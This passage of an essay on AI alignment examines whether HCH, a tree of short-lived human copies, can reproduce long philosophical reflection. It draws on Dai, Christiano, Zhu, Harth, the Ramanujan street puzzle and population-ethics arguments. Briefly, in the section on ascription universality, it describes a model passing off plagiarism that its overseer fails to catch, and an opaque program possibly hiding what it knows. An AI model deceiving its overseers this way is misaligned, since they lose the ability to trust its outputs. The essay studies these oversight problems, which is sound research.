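William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could ever know they had solved metaphilosophy. In the comments on Dai's 2019 post, he suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing their answers with each other and with human reasoning kept out of the training data. HCH could supply some of that human reasoning. Saunders considered it a good candidate for a process worth protecting and running, though it might have bugs to work out. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people would have some reason to trust them. Their answers could differ, as long as each model rated the others' answers as acceptable and not disastrous.

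This proposal could show whether a missing C makes a practical difference. Researchers could give the same question to copies who each have a day and to people who have a year, then see whether the people find the copies' conclusion acceptable. If they regularly don't, short turns are losing something important. Agreement would be encouraging, but it would cover only the questions the researchers thought to ask.

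Dai similarly objected that the models might share an error that nobody knew to test for, and that they might all fail on entire classes of philosophical problem that nobody has discovered yet. Newcomb's problem, about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, dates only from the 1960s. A test of decision-making written before then would have left out the issues that Newcomb's problem raised.

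Dai preferred to put some of the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe and productive environment, where they could delegate to other reasoning processes but would be under no time pressure to do so. These people would keep changing as they worked. They could use a tree of copies for some questions, and stop if they came to distrust the results. Saunders doubted that anyone knew how to specify a process that would certainly reach the right outcome. Dai granted that the details were missing, but didn't think they would be hugely difficult to work out.

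### Overseers who keep thinking

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) explains why Dai thinks so much depends on this. A good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard, and Dai knew of only five ways to get them with advanced AI around:

1. People answer the important questions first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
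3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to do it.
4. Humanity stops technological progress for a long reflection.
5. AI systems stay under their users' control, and protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have found the answers.

HCH belongs under the third route. Dai argued that something is likely to go wrong on every route, because developers compete, governments fail to coordinate, and people's values are easy to corrupt.

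Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, was most optimistic about the fifth. He expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, since many people already do, and to have their AI systems be careful about it. If solving metaphilosophy turned out to be the best approach, the overseers could work on it with the AI's help, which should be easier than working on it now.

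Dai replied that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so an AI that is poor at philosophy won't be much help with it. Dai also worried that an AI's questions might corrupt the overseer who answers them. Shah pointed out that such a question would presumably do the same harm if the overseer thought of it alone, and that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and the overseer had a theory of which ones were risky.

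They also disagreed about how good at philosophy AI would become. Shah expected AI systems to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and noted that the internet has plenty of philosophy for them to learn from. Dai answered that it probably has at least ten times as much science and engineering, and that scientists can also check their ideas by experiment. Shah accepted this for systems that learn philosophy directly. If progress has to go through human reasoning, as it does in iterated amplification, he thought Dai's point was a reason for pessimism about solving metaphilosophy, but he didn't think it showed that AI would speed up technology more than philosophy.

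Shah's overseers are living people who use AI for years and remember what they have learned, so they keep all three of Dai's parts. If Shah is right, amplification could be a valuable tool for people who keep thinking. That doesn't support the stronger claim that the output of HCH already is H's considered judgment, because nobody in HCH thinks for more than a day.

But the hidden state that lets someone become a better philosopher can also make them more dogmatic, or more devoted to an AI system that flatters them, and they may not notice. A copy in HCH starts fresh each time, which protects it from this gradual corruption. This is probably the best argument for leaving C out. However, H must then already be a good enough philosopher, and Zhu guessed that very few people are.

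### Whether philosophy is exceptional

Everything so far assumes that philosophers depend on C more than scientists do. Timothy Williamson's view of philosophy gives a reason to doubt this. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* draws from his work the claims that philosophers' methods aren't starkly different from those of other researchers, and that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people, with no special need for visionaries. If so, many AI systems should be able to work on different subproblems at once, as they could in a science. A chemist's experience also shapes how they think, but other chemists can still build on their published results after they retire.

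Williamson has also argued that philosophers sometimes progress by building better and better models (mentioned in the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, 2017). This would suit HCH well. One copy can send a message containing, for example, a simplified model of how people should update their beliefs, along with its assumptions and known failures, and the next copy can improve the model without having helped develop it.

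Dai thinks it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy, since people understand how science works much better than how philosophy does. The first reply to the post about Williamson points out that mathematicians have logic and set theory as formal accounts of their subject, and that science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. Both accounts are far from perfect, but according to the reply, philosophers have nothing remotely like them.

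Another commenter gave a reason that bears directly on splitting. Geometers agree on definitions of points and lines and then get on with their proofs, whereas philosophers have to keep asking whether their concepts fit the world, even while they are using them. So a copy who gets a geometrical lemma can take the terms as given, but one who gets a step in an argument about personal identity may have to reconsider what a person is. The post's author replied that scientists also rely on words and concepts that might mislead them, so the difference may be one of degree. That seems right, and it would mean that HCH suits some parts of philosophy, such as formal work on probability, much better than others. (The author still thinks Dai is more likely to be correct than Williamson, though not confidently.)

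A commenter on Dai's 2019 post argued that philosophers are best at separating a manageable piece from a big question for another science to work on. On this view, choosing the piece is the philosophical part. In HCH, H has to do that with whatever understanding of the question H had at the start, so the argument supports factored cognition less than it first seems to.

Asking the copies for a better method first wouldn't avoid the problem. Williamson counts metaphilosophy as a part of philosophy, not something above it, and Dai's reply to Shah assumes much the same. So the copies would answer "How should we do philosophy?" with the same habits they bring to every other philosophical question.

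Carlsmith puts less weight on correct methods. In his 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, he describes extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, as an important part of what philosophers do. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people may still want it done in their own way, even if they can't describe it. Imitation has an advantage here, because a copy of H extends H's concepts as H would, without anyone having to write down the rule. But people also revise their concepts over years of living with the consequences and arguing with others. If that is part of their way of doing philosophy, a copy that has only one day reproduces only some of it.

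Carlsmith also thinks people can postpone most of these questions. They need to take the next few steps well, but they don't yet have to know how to solve every philosophical problem, or even which procedure would. This makes the limits of HCH less alarming, since a tree unsuited to a million years of reflection might still give good advice on next year's decisions. Carlsmith makes an exception for the concept of manipulation. A superintelligent AI would have to apply it, in ways people would endorse, to situations they can't understand, and may have to do so early on.

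In a guest post for Forethought, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes a way to improve the judges. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with its conclusions. Researchers would use the grades to produce better systems, which would grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write, as many readers of Derek Parfit can. In Dai's terms, each generation has a new A and B, so the scheme has a rough substitute for C that HCH lacks. But each generation of judges also decides what counts as an improvement in the next. In a later interview for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Adelstein accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled and never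 agree.

The post also describes a plan by Carl Shulman in which developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving intuitions more or less weight relative to simplicity. They would test which system did best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then trust it on philosophy. Researchers could choose between possible Hs in the same way. Adelstein concedes that in ethics good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and a forecasting contest doesn't test those intuitions.

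Adelstein would be most confident in conclusions that very different methods all reach. This is a reason to build separate HCH trees from people who disagree, such as a committed Kantian and a committed utilitarian, and to see where their answers agree. Agreement between two such trees would be better evidence than agreement among a billion copies of either person. Carlsmith's caution would still apply, since philosophers can reach a consensus and be wrong.

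## Ramanujan and insight that cannot be put into words

A second test of whether a tree of copies leaves something out uses a real mathematician, Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), instead of an imagined philosopher. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He credited his family goddess with the ideas and described visions of scrolls covered in mathematics. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results, since that is roughly how other mathematicians checked them, but sees no reason to think such steps could have produced them. As far as Zhu knew, nobody since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style.

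Zhu quotes a well-known story about Ramanujan. P. C. Mahalanobis, a friend of his at Cambridge, read him a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the answer for every possible street. Asked how he did it, he said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then "the answer came to my mind". Rohin Shah has cited the same story as the kind of case that would be hard for factored cognition, because the insight doesn't seem to split into smaller steps.

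### What the tree would have to know

Zhu aimed the example at a condition called ascription universality, which Christiano set out in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, a group of reasoners meets the condition if it knows everything that any sufficiently simple computation can be said to know. This matters for safety. Suppose a model asked for an original story copies one from an obscure book. An overseer will reward the plagiarism unless they know about the book, which they will if they know everything the model knows.

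We can find out what HCH believes by asking it. We can't ask a chess program, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of inferring a program's beliefs from its behavior. For example, we can assume that the program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it believes a pawn is worth. The method of inference must not supply the difficult reasoning itself, so a program that prints "yes" for every input doesn't count as believing Fermat's Last Theorem.

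He then needs a way to say that one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Write 𝔼 for the expectations of some onlooker, 𝔼¹ for those of the tree and 𝔼² for those of the computation. The tree "epistemically dominates" the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Whatever the onlooker learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X is the estimate they expect from the tree. For example, if they learn that the tree's estimate of the chance of rain is 70 per cent and the computation's is 20 per cent, their own estimate is 70 per cent.

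Christiano used the onlooker because he had no definition of knowledge or justified belief to use instead. He hoped for a better version that needed no onlooker, but remarked that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes. So the test of whether to trust the tree depends on an unsolved problem in philosophy.

No tree with a fixed budget could capture the knowledge in every computation, since there is always a bigger computation. Christiano therefore lets the tree's budget grow. He provisionally assumed that HCH with a budget of kN dominates any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N, for some constant k. If k is 10, HCH needs a budget of ten million to understand a program that takes a million steps. He hadn't proved this, and he doubted that an unrestricted version of the tree would satisfy this assumption, because people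 behave badly when given arbitrary inputs.

If Christiano's assumption is right, the tree should contain all the knowledge of a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did, using k times as much computation as the program.

### The cost of taking an insight apart

Wei Dai guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the program, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick. The copies might have to untangle a very convoluted algorithm. They might also need new theory, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. If the number of steps needed grew with the square of N, a program of a million steps would take a trillion steps to understand. The multiple would be larger for larger programs,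 so no constant k would be enough.

The tree could get the program's theorems with less work by simulating it, with each copy carrying out a few instructions. But then the copies would have a list of theorems and no idea what else the program had worked out, or whether it was hiding anything. Someone replying to Dai suggested a weaker rule for when the tree is used to screen for dangerous computations, which is to reject anything the copies can't understand within the budget. That is safe, but it would reject a program like Ramanujan as well as the dangerous ones.

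Christiano had partly anticipated the difficulty. He accepted that an argument for why a method works may be much longer than the method and much harder to find. In such cases he wanted the tree to learn from the method's track record. It is fairly easy to notice that a program predicts well, but hard to interpret the rest of what goes on inside it, and he could only hope that this wouldn't be much harder than finding the program. He and Dai agreed about where the difficulty was and disagreed mainly about how large it would be.

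### The street puzzle in one minute

All this assumes that Ramanujan's insight was opaque. A commenter on Zhu's post thought the story exaggerated, and the puzzle is the best evidence for that. Waldschmidt (2022) works out the puzzle in full in *On the Ramanujan street puzzle of Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*. Let m be the number of the house and n the number of houses.

1. The houses to the left add up to m(m − 1)/2. Those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives 2m² = n(n + 1).
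2. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 to both sides gives 8m² + 1 = (2n + 1)².
3. With x = 2n + 1 and y = 2m, this becomes x² − 2y² = 1.

The last line is a case of Pell's equation, x² − dy² = 1, where x and y must be whole numbers. Number theorists know it well. Brahmagupta solved the case d = 92 in the year 628, with x = 1151 and y = 120.

The link to continued fractions is just as familiar. Dividing by y² gives (x/y)² = 2 + 1/y², so x/y must be a fraction very slightly larger than √2. The standard way to find such fractions is to write

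√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

and cut it off at successive points, which gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 17/12 corresponds to house 6 in a street of 8, and 99/70 to house 35 in a street of 49. Then 577/408 gives house 204 in a street of 288, which is the answer to the puzzle. The next solution is house 1,189 in a street of 1,681, far too long.

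John Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, guesses that Ramanujan had a neater continued fraction in mind, 3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)). Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, whose denominators are the house numbers.

The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see the way to Pell's equation in about 60 seconds, and would then think of continued fractions almost instantly. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for years. The famous story about the taxi also seems less magical with some background. Ramanujan told a visitor that 1729, the number of the visitor's taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who has worked through Ramanujan's notebooks theorem by theorem, says that Ramanujan had written this down before he came to Cambridge.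 Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step of his results. I think the commenter's correction is right for the story that Zhu and Shah both rely on, but the commenter admitted to having read little about Ramanujan, and we can't tell from one puzzle how he found his stranger formulas.

This helps HCH less than one might expect. If Ramanujan's insight was recognition, it isn't mysterious, and a tree could in principle contain it. But he acquired that recognition through years of practice, and a copy has one day. Someone who knows only school algebra could reach x² − 2y² = 1 without realizing that it was useful. They could still solve the original puzzle by having a few hundred copies each try one house number. Mahalanobis himself had found the answer by trial and error. They could also ask whether the equation has a name, and another copy could look it up. One missing piece of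 recognition is easy to replace in this way, but an expert uses thousands of them to decide which equations to write down in the first place.

### The step that nobody can split

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, draws a similar conclusion about thinking in general. However finely a tree divides a question, each copy must use the answers it receives to solve its own piece, and it does this entirely in its own head. In *Intuition*, Harth asks what that thinking involves.

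Harth argues that the usual definition of intuition, knowledge gained without conscious reasoning, covers far too much. Someone who catches a ball has in effect predicted its path without being aware of the calculation, but nobody calls the catch an insight. A mathematician may feel at once that a conjecture is true, find a short proof two minutes later, and then cite the proof, although it had nothing to do with why they believed the conjecture. Harth concludes that people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, and that there is only one kind of thinking, most of whose steps are always hidden.

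Harth calls the things a brain can do in one such hidden step its cognitive primitives. For most adults, computing 8 × 5 is one. A chess master has primitives for judging a position at a glance, and Ramanujan had one that took him from a street puzzle to a continued fraction. A tree can't split a primitive, so it must either help H form new ones or rely on those H already has. Forming new ones generally takes talent and a great many examples. Harth doubts that mastering a field literally takes the popular figure of 10,000 hours, but says that anything of that order is out of reach for a copy in HCH. Choosing an expert as H gives the tree better primitives at the start but doesn't let it add many more.

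Harth later added a rough model of why this matters. In the model, each answered question increases a person's understanding of a problem by a fraction c, because people who understand more ask better questions. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. A copy that gains a tenth from each answer and has time for thirty answers ends up with about 17 times its initial understanding. Someone who thinks alone for decades might gain only a ten-thousandth from each question, but after a million questions the factor exceeds 10⁴³. Harth thinks asking other copies for the best question doesn't overcome this limit, because good questions mostly come from the answers to earlier ones.

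The numbers in such a model mean little, and the model doesn't account for the fact that a chain of copies isn't limited to thirty questions. Harth replies that every handover turns understanding into text and back, and that text conveys primitives worst.

### Checking an insight without having it

Mathematicians can get round much of this because they don't need to share an insight in order to use it. Anyone can confirm that house 204 is right. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. The general solution is nearly as easy to test. Given one pair (x, y) that satisfies the equation, the pair (3x + 4y, 2x + 3y) satisfies it too, and one can verify this by multiplying out:

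(3x + 4y)² − 2(2x + 3y)² = x² − 2y².

A copy who has never heard of Pell could check this line in a few minutes and would then know that the puzzle has infinitely many solutions. Proving that there are no others takes longer, but a reader can follow that proof line by line too. Harth suspects that following arguments takes only a limited set of skills, while nobody can set a limit on the skills needed to find them. A formal proof doesn't even need a human reader, since a program can check it, whether it came from one mathematician or a team of AI agents.

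So in mathematics, Zhu's challenge is less serious than it looks. A tree that couldn't have produced Ramanujan's formulas could still take them from Ramanujan, or from an opaque program, and accept the ones it proved.

Philosophers have a few partial substitutes for proof. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers usually dispute the premises, and checking an argument step by step has its own limits. A counterexample such as Gettier's stopped clock comes closer to a proof because a copy could judge it in a minute, so refutations may pass through a tree almost as well as proofs do. But judging this one depends on the reader's own sense that the person looking at the clock doesn't know the time. That sense is one of Harth's primitives, and a reader who lacks it can't get it by calculation.

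There is usually no such quick test for a positive theory, say of free will or personal identity. We can then rely only on the agreement of people who have thought about it for a long time and on the track record of whoever proposed it. HCH has no such agreement to draw on unless it borrows those people's conclusions. Christiano proposed track records as a fallback for opaque programs, and one reply to Dai explained how this would work for Ramanujan. If his intuitions are repeatedly proved true, it becomes reasonable to trust them on statements that nobody can prove yet.

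The weakness of this is that a good record fits two hypotheses equally well: that the source is right about everything, and that it is right only where people can check. Suppose H starts with odds of 51 to 49 in favor of the first. Under both hypotheses, every checked theorem will be true, so after a thousand successes the odds are still 51 to 49. In mathematics this problem is often temporary, because a conjecture that nobody can check today may have a proof in ten years, but a philosopher's claims about free will may never become checkable. If a reasoner as gifted as Ramanujan offered the tree a theory of free will and couldn't explain where it came from, a perfect record in number theory would not change H's trust in that theory.

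## Four philosophical arguments taken apart step by step

If a gifted reasoner offers an argument along with a theory, the tree is in a better position, because separate copies can check the steps. Each copy makes a local check, judging one step without seeing the rest of the argument. Such checks can be enough in mathematics but often aren't in philosophy. Four examples from the literature show different ways the local answers can look fine while the result is wrong or in doubt. The philosophers who wrote about them weren't discussing HCH. Running their examples through a tree of copies is only an illustration, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how common it would be.

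### Ten thousand grains

Historians usually credit the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, because a single grain can't make the difference. If two don't, then three don't. Anyone who goes on like this will conclude that 10,000 grains don't make a heap, which is false.

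The argument has 9,999 steps of the same form, and a tree could give each one to a different copy. One copy gets "If 4,011 grains don't make a heap, then 4,012 don't", to which there is no obvious objection. Suppose each copy cautiously gives its own step a probability of 0.9999.

The logician Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt can pass from the premises of an argument to its conclusion. Write U for the uncertainty of a claim, which is one minus its probability. If the conclusion C follows from premises A₁ to Aₙ, then

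U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + U(A₂) + … + U(Aₙ).

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains this bound with a matchbox. The box is one unit long, and two broken matches measure 0.9 and 0.8. If both lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the chance that both are true is at least 0.7. A conclusion that follows from them has an uncertainty of at most 0.3, the sum of their uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2.

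For the heap, the sum is 9,999 × 0.0001, or 0.9999. So the conclusion may have a probability of only 0.0001, although no copy had more than a tiny doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) adds that uncertainty can actually reach the bound if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, as it does here. For example, exactly one step might be false, with nobody having any idea which. Each copy would then be right to be about 99.99 per cent confident, and the argument would still be certain to contain a false step. (If the errors were independent, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that every step was true.)

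H could ask for more precise answers, but people can't give them. If each step had a probability of 0.99999, the conclusion would be at least 90 per cent likely. So the fifth decimal place determines whether the argument is worthless or fairly good. Edgington defends exact numbers for degrees of belief as an idealization, but warns that interesting results shouldn't depend on small numerical differences, as this one does.

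Some theories of vagueness imply, more strangely, that none of the copies has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes Hans Kamp's view that each step is true in its own context, which consists of the sentences the speaker has accepted so far, but that the general claim that one more grain never matters is false. Similarly, Raffman and Hyde (2025), in *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, say that people will classify an age of 23,725 days (65 years) as old when they compare it with one day more, and as middle-aged when they compare it with one day less.

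Someone who goes through the whole series alone has to change their answer somewhere. Diana Raffman suggests that they are then also inclined to take back some of their most recent answers. No copy in the tree reaches that point, because each one takes only one step. Critics object that Raffman explains how speakers behave but doesn't address the logical puzzle. This objection matters less for HCH, which consists entirely of people's judgments.

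The best reply is that H can ask another copy directly whether 10,000 grains make a heap. This takes one sentence, and it works. H can also have each copy report a probability, then add up the doubts and distrust long chains of reasoning. This takes little effort too, and it leaves short arguments usable. As Adams and Levine observed, people who reason from two to four probable premises are unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion.

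But the direct question helps only because everybody can recognize a heap. Some philosophers use a similar chain to compare populations. Each step makes people 0.1 per cent worse off and multiplies their number by a hundred, which many would call an improvement. After about 4,600 steps, welfare has fallen from 100 to 1, on a scale where life stops being worth living at 0. Philosophers disagree about whether the last population is better than the first, so H can't dismiss the argument by asking a copy to judge the conclusion directly.

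### A conclusion that counts against its premises

Derek Parfit reached the same conclusion in far fewer steps and called it the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world full of happy people, a world of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better if it had enough of them. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues for it by comparing three worlds.

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare | Average welfare |
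|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument has three premises:

1. Making everyone better off and adding people with worthwhile lives makes a world better. So A+ is better than A.
2. If two worlds have the same people, and one has more welfare in total and on average, more equally distributed, then that world is better. So Z is better than A+.
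3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. So Z is better than A.

Three copies who each saw only one premise would probably each accept the one they saw. Huemer also made the first premise harder to reject than it was in Parfit's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that in Parfit's version the original people stay exactly as well off as before, so someone could say that adding the others makes the world neither better nor worse. Huemer removed this objection by giving the original people an extra point each. The step is now more likely to pass a local check, but the conclusion is no easier to accept.

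This argument has only three premises, so small doubts don't add up as they did with the heap. If H is 95 per cent sure of each premise, Adams's bound makes the conclusion at least 85 per cent likely. H can also work backwards from the conclusion. If H gives it a 10 per cent chance, the uncertainties of the three premises must add up to at least 0.9, so at least one premise can be no more than 70 per cent likely. H might have thought that premise nearly certain before seeing what it helped to prove.

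People reason the same way when they give up a moral principle because it would let a surgeon kill one patient to save five. Philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore, who was surer that he knew a pencil existed than of any principle implying that he didn't. Logic rules out accepting all the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion, but it doesn't determine whether to reject a premise or accept the conclusion.

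The search for a reflective equilibrium between principles and judgments makes this move a general method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A philosopher who uses it can't reach a final verdict on a premise without considering what it implies. For example, Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels are among the few philosophers who deny the third premise, transitivity, but Huemer points out that even they acknowledge its powerful intuitive appeal. A copy who saw only that premise would have little reason to object to it.

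H can deal with this by sending the whole argument to one copy and asking which claim to give up. This works and takes little effort, because the three worlds and three principles fit on half a page. The copy may not resolve the conflict in a day but can at least see it.

The local checks are still worth having. Huemer suspects that people reject the conclusion partly because they imagine living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happier, ignoring how many more people get to live in Z. People also can't picture large numbers, so a billion people feel much like a million. Copies who judged the premises without knowing where they led couldn't have adjusted their answers to avoid an unwelcome result. H would do best to collect these blind judgments first, then give them to a copy who can see the whole argument.

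Parts of the final weighing can also be split up. Huemer proposes five questions to ask about an intuition that conflicts with an argument:

- Does it conflict with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared?
- Is there a plausible account of the biases or mistakes that might produce it?
- Do several independent arguments count against it?
- Does it lack support from other intuitions and from any satisfactory theory?
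- Does the opposite view have a natural explanation?

For instance, a copy could research biases in comparing populations without knowing much about the rest. But Huemer says none of the five is decisive, so somebody has to weigh the answers together.

Sending the conclusion back down takes more work. In one paragraph, H can tell a copy who accepted the first premise that it helps lead to the conclusion that Z is better than A, and ask for a fresh answer. But if a hundred other answers rely on the same premise, H has to ask for each of those again, and any revisions may affect still more answers.

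Some evidence suggests that explicit steps can capture reflective equilibrium. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model in which a theory and a set of commitments adjust to each other, and computer simulations of the model showed that this can improve the commitments. The process still has to compare the theory with all the commitments it is meant to fit. John Rawls, who made the method famous, wanted people to consider every theory they might plausibly adopt, along with all the relevant philosophical arguments. A copy can take in one argument about population, but not all of these commitments, theories and arguments.

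### Three judges and two premises

People may also disagree about the steps, as the judges in Ought's film-review experiment could. One precaution is to ask several people about each step and take the majority's answer. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) explain how this can go wrong, using the example of a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the defendant breached it (Q).

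| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the premises and not liable if it votes on the conclusion.

List and Pettit also give a case where majority votes on the premises lead to a decision that nobody supports. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each claim has the support of two employees, but no employee accepts all three, so everyone opposes the sacrifice. If a tree used the majority answer on each premise, its final answer would be to buy the guard.

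The same thing can happen with free will. Let P now be "people act freely only if they could have done otherwise", and let Q be "if earlier causes determine everything people do, nobody could have done otherwise". Together these imply that nobody acts freely if earlier causes determine everything people do. One philosopher accepts only P, a second accepts only Q, and a third accepts both. Two of the three reject the conclusion, yet a majority vote on each premise would commit the group to it.

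Adding judges makes this worse. Suppose philosophers in general are equally divided among these three positions. If one randomly chosen philosopher judges P and another judges Q, both premises pass four times out of nine. If a hundred judge each premise and the majority decides, both almost always pass, so the tree nearly always reaches a conclusion that two-thirds of philosophers reject.

Nor is the problem confined to majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgments, including everything that follows from them, if it must also do the following:

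- work for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments;
- give everyone's judgments equal weight;
- treat every proposition in the same way.

H can escape the theorem by giving up one of these requirements. H could take votes on the premises only and derive the rest, which is what the tree does by default. This keeps the results consistent, but people may disagree about which claims to treat as premises, and the second and third judges might each want to start from a different one. H could also overrule the majority, since H has the final say. To do this sensibly, H would need to see how each person voted on the whole argument, because the totals wouldn't show the conflict.

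A stricter voting rule avoids contradictions without giving anyone special authority, but may leave questions open. With k claims, the group accepts a claim only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. For three claims that means more than two-thirds, so none in the table passes. List and Pettit think this would paralyse most groups, because they have to act. It is less of a problem for a tree that only gives philosophical advice, where "there isn't enough agreement" may be a useful answer. But with twenty claims, each would need more than 95 per cent support.

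When an argument is short, it is better to show each judge all of it. In the free-will case, this means each judge reads two extra sentences, and H learns that most people reject the conclusion but disagree about why.

A longer argument may need a rule from research on debate before a human judge. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), considered a debater who knows that claims A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Under their rule, the debater answers about B by assuming that the opponent's earlier claim A is true. The debater can then give A a 50 per cent chance of being true, and B no chance if A is true. Similarly, H could ask a copy to assume P is true when answering about Q. Longer arguments take more work to check this way, since a copy who checks the fiftieth step may have to consider the previous forty-nine.

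### Questions that start in the wrong place

A decomposition can fail before anyone checks a step, because H has split a question that H should have rejected. Suppose H asks how many grains it takes to make a heap. The natural method is to ask whether the smallest heap has more than 5,000 grains, then keep halving the remaining range. After at most 14 rounds, the tree will return a number, say 3,217. That answer is absurdly precise, even though each copy may have answered its own question sensibly.

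Supervaluationism, one of the main theories of vagueness, can explain what went wrong. On this theory, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. Each way of making "heap" precise puts a cut-off somewhere, so it is true that there is some cut-off. But no number is the cut-off on all of them, so it is not true of any particular number that it is the cut-off. H confuses these two claims in the question, and the first split repeats the confusion.

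A drawback of this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that it allows "some number is the cut-off" to be true although "this number is the cut-off" isn't true of any number. Epistemicists think there is a sharp cut-off that nobody can discover. If they are right, H's question is meaningful, but searching for the answer is hopeless. So H needs a view about vagueness before deciding whether to split the question.

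A harder example comes from population ethics, where some philosophers deny that one world can simply be better than another. According to Huemer, Peter Geach held that something can be a good pen, for instance, but can't simply be good, and that "event" is too broad a category to have standards of its own. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that all goodness is goodness in some way, such as being good for a person or a purpose, and that nobody can improve the world as a whole. If they are right, comparing A with Z doesn't make sense. Starting a tree by comparing A with A+ presupposes that such comparisons do make sense, and every copy below will probably inherit this assumption.

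Huemer disagrees. He asks himself whether a billion lives barely worth living would be better than a million wonderful ones, and it seems to him that he clearly understands the question.

H can ask a copy whether the question is well posed before splitting it. This takes one copy's time and would probably work for the heap, since many people would object to the question as soon as they heard it. It is less reliable for "better", because the copy's judgment depends on H's own understanding of the word. If H thinks like Huemer, the copy will find nothing wrong with the question, but if H thinks like Thomson, the copy will reject it. If H has never come across the distinction, a copy also has to invent it. Checking every question further down would roughly double the number of questions, and the copies there would know least about the role "better" has to play in the argument.

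Barnes and Christiano ran into a simpler version of this in their physics debates, where the wording of a problem was sometimes ambiguous. They let debaters question a "question-definer", who explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate. That is reasonable in physics, because someone can read similar problems and work out which simplifications to make, but it wouldn't settle an argument over whether "better" makes sense.

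They also stopped asking whether a claim was true and instead asked which of two answers was better. This change is more useful here because an answer like "this question assumes there is a cut-off, and there isn't" can then be judged against a number. That answer takes only a sentence to state, but somebody has to think of it.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

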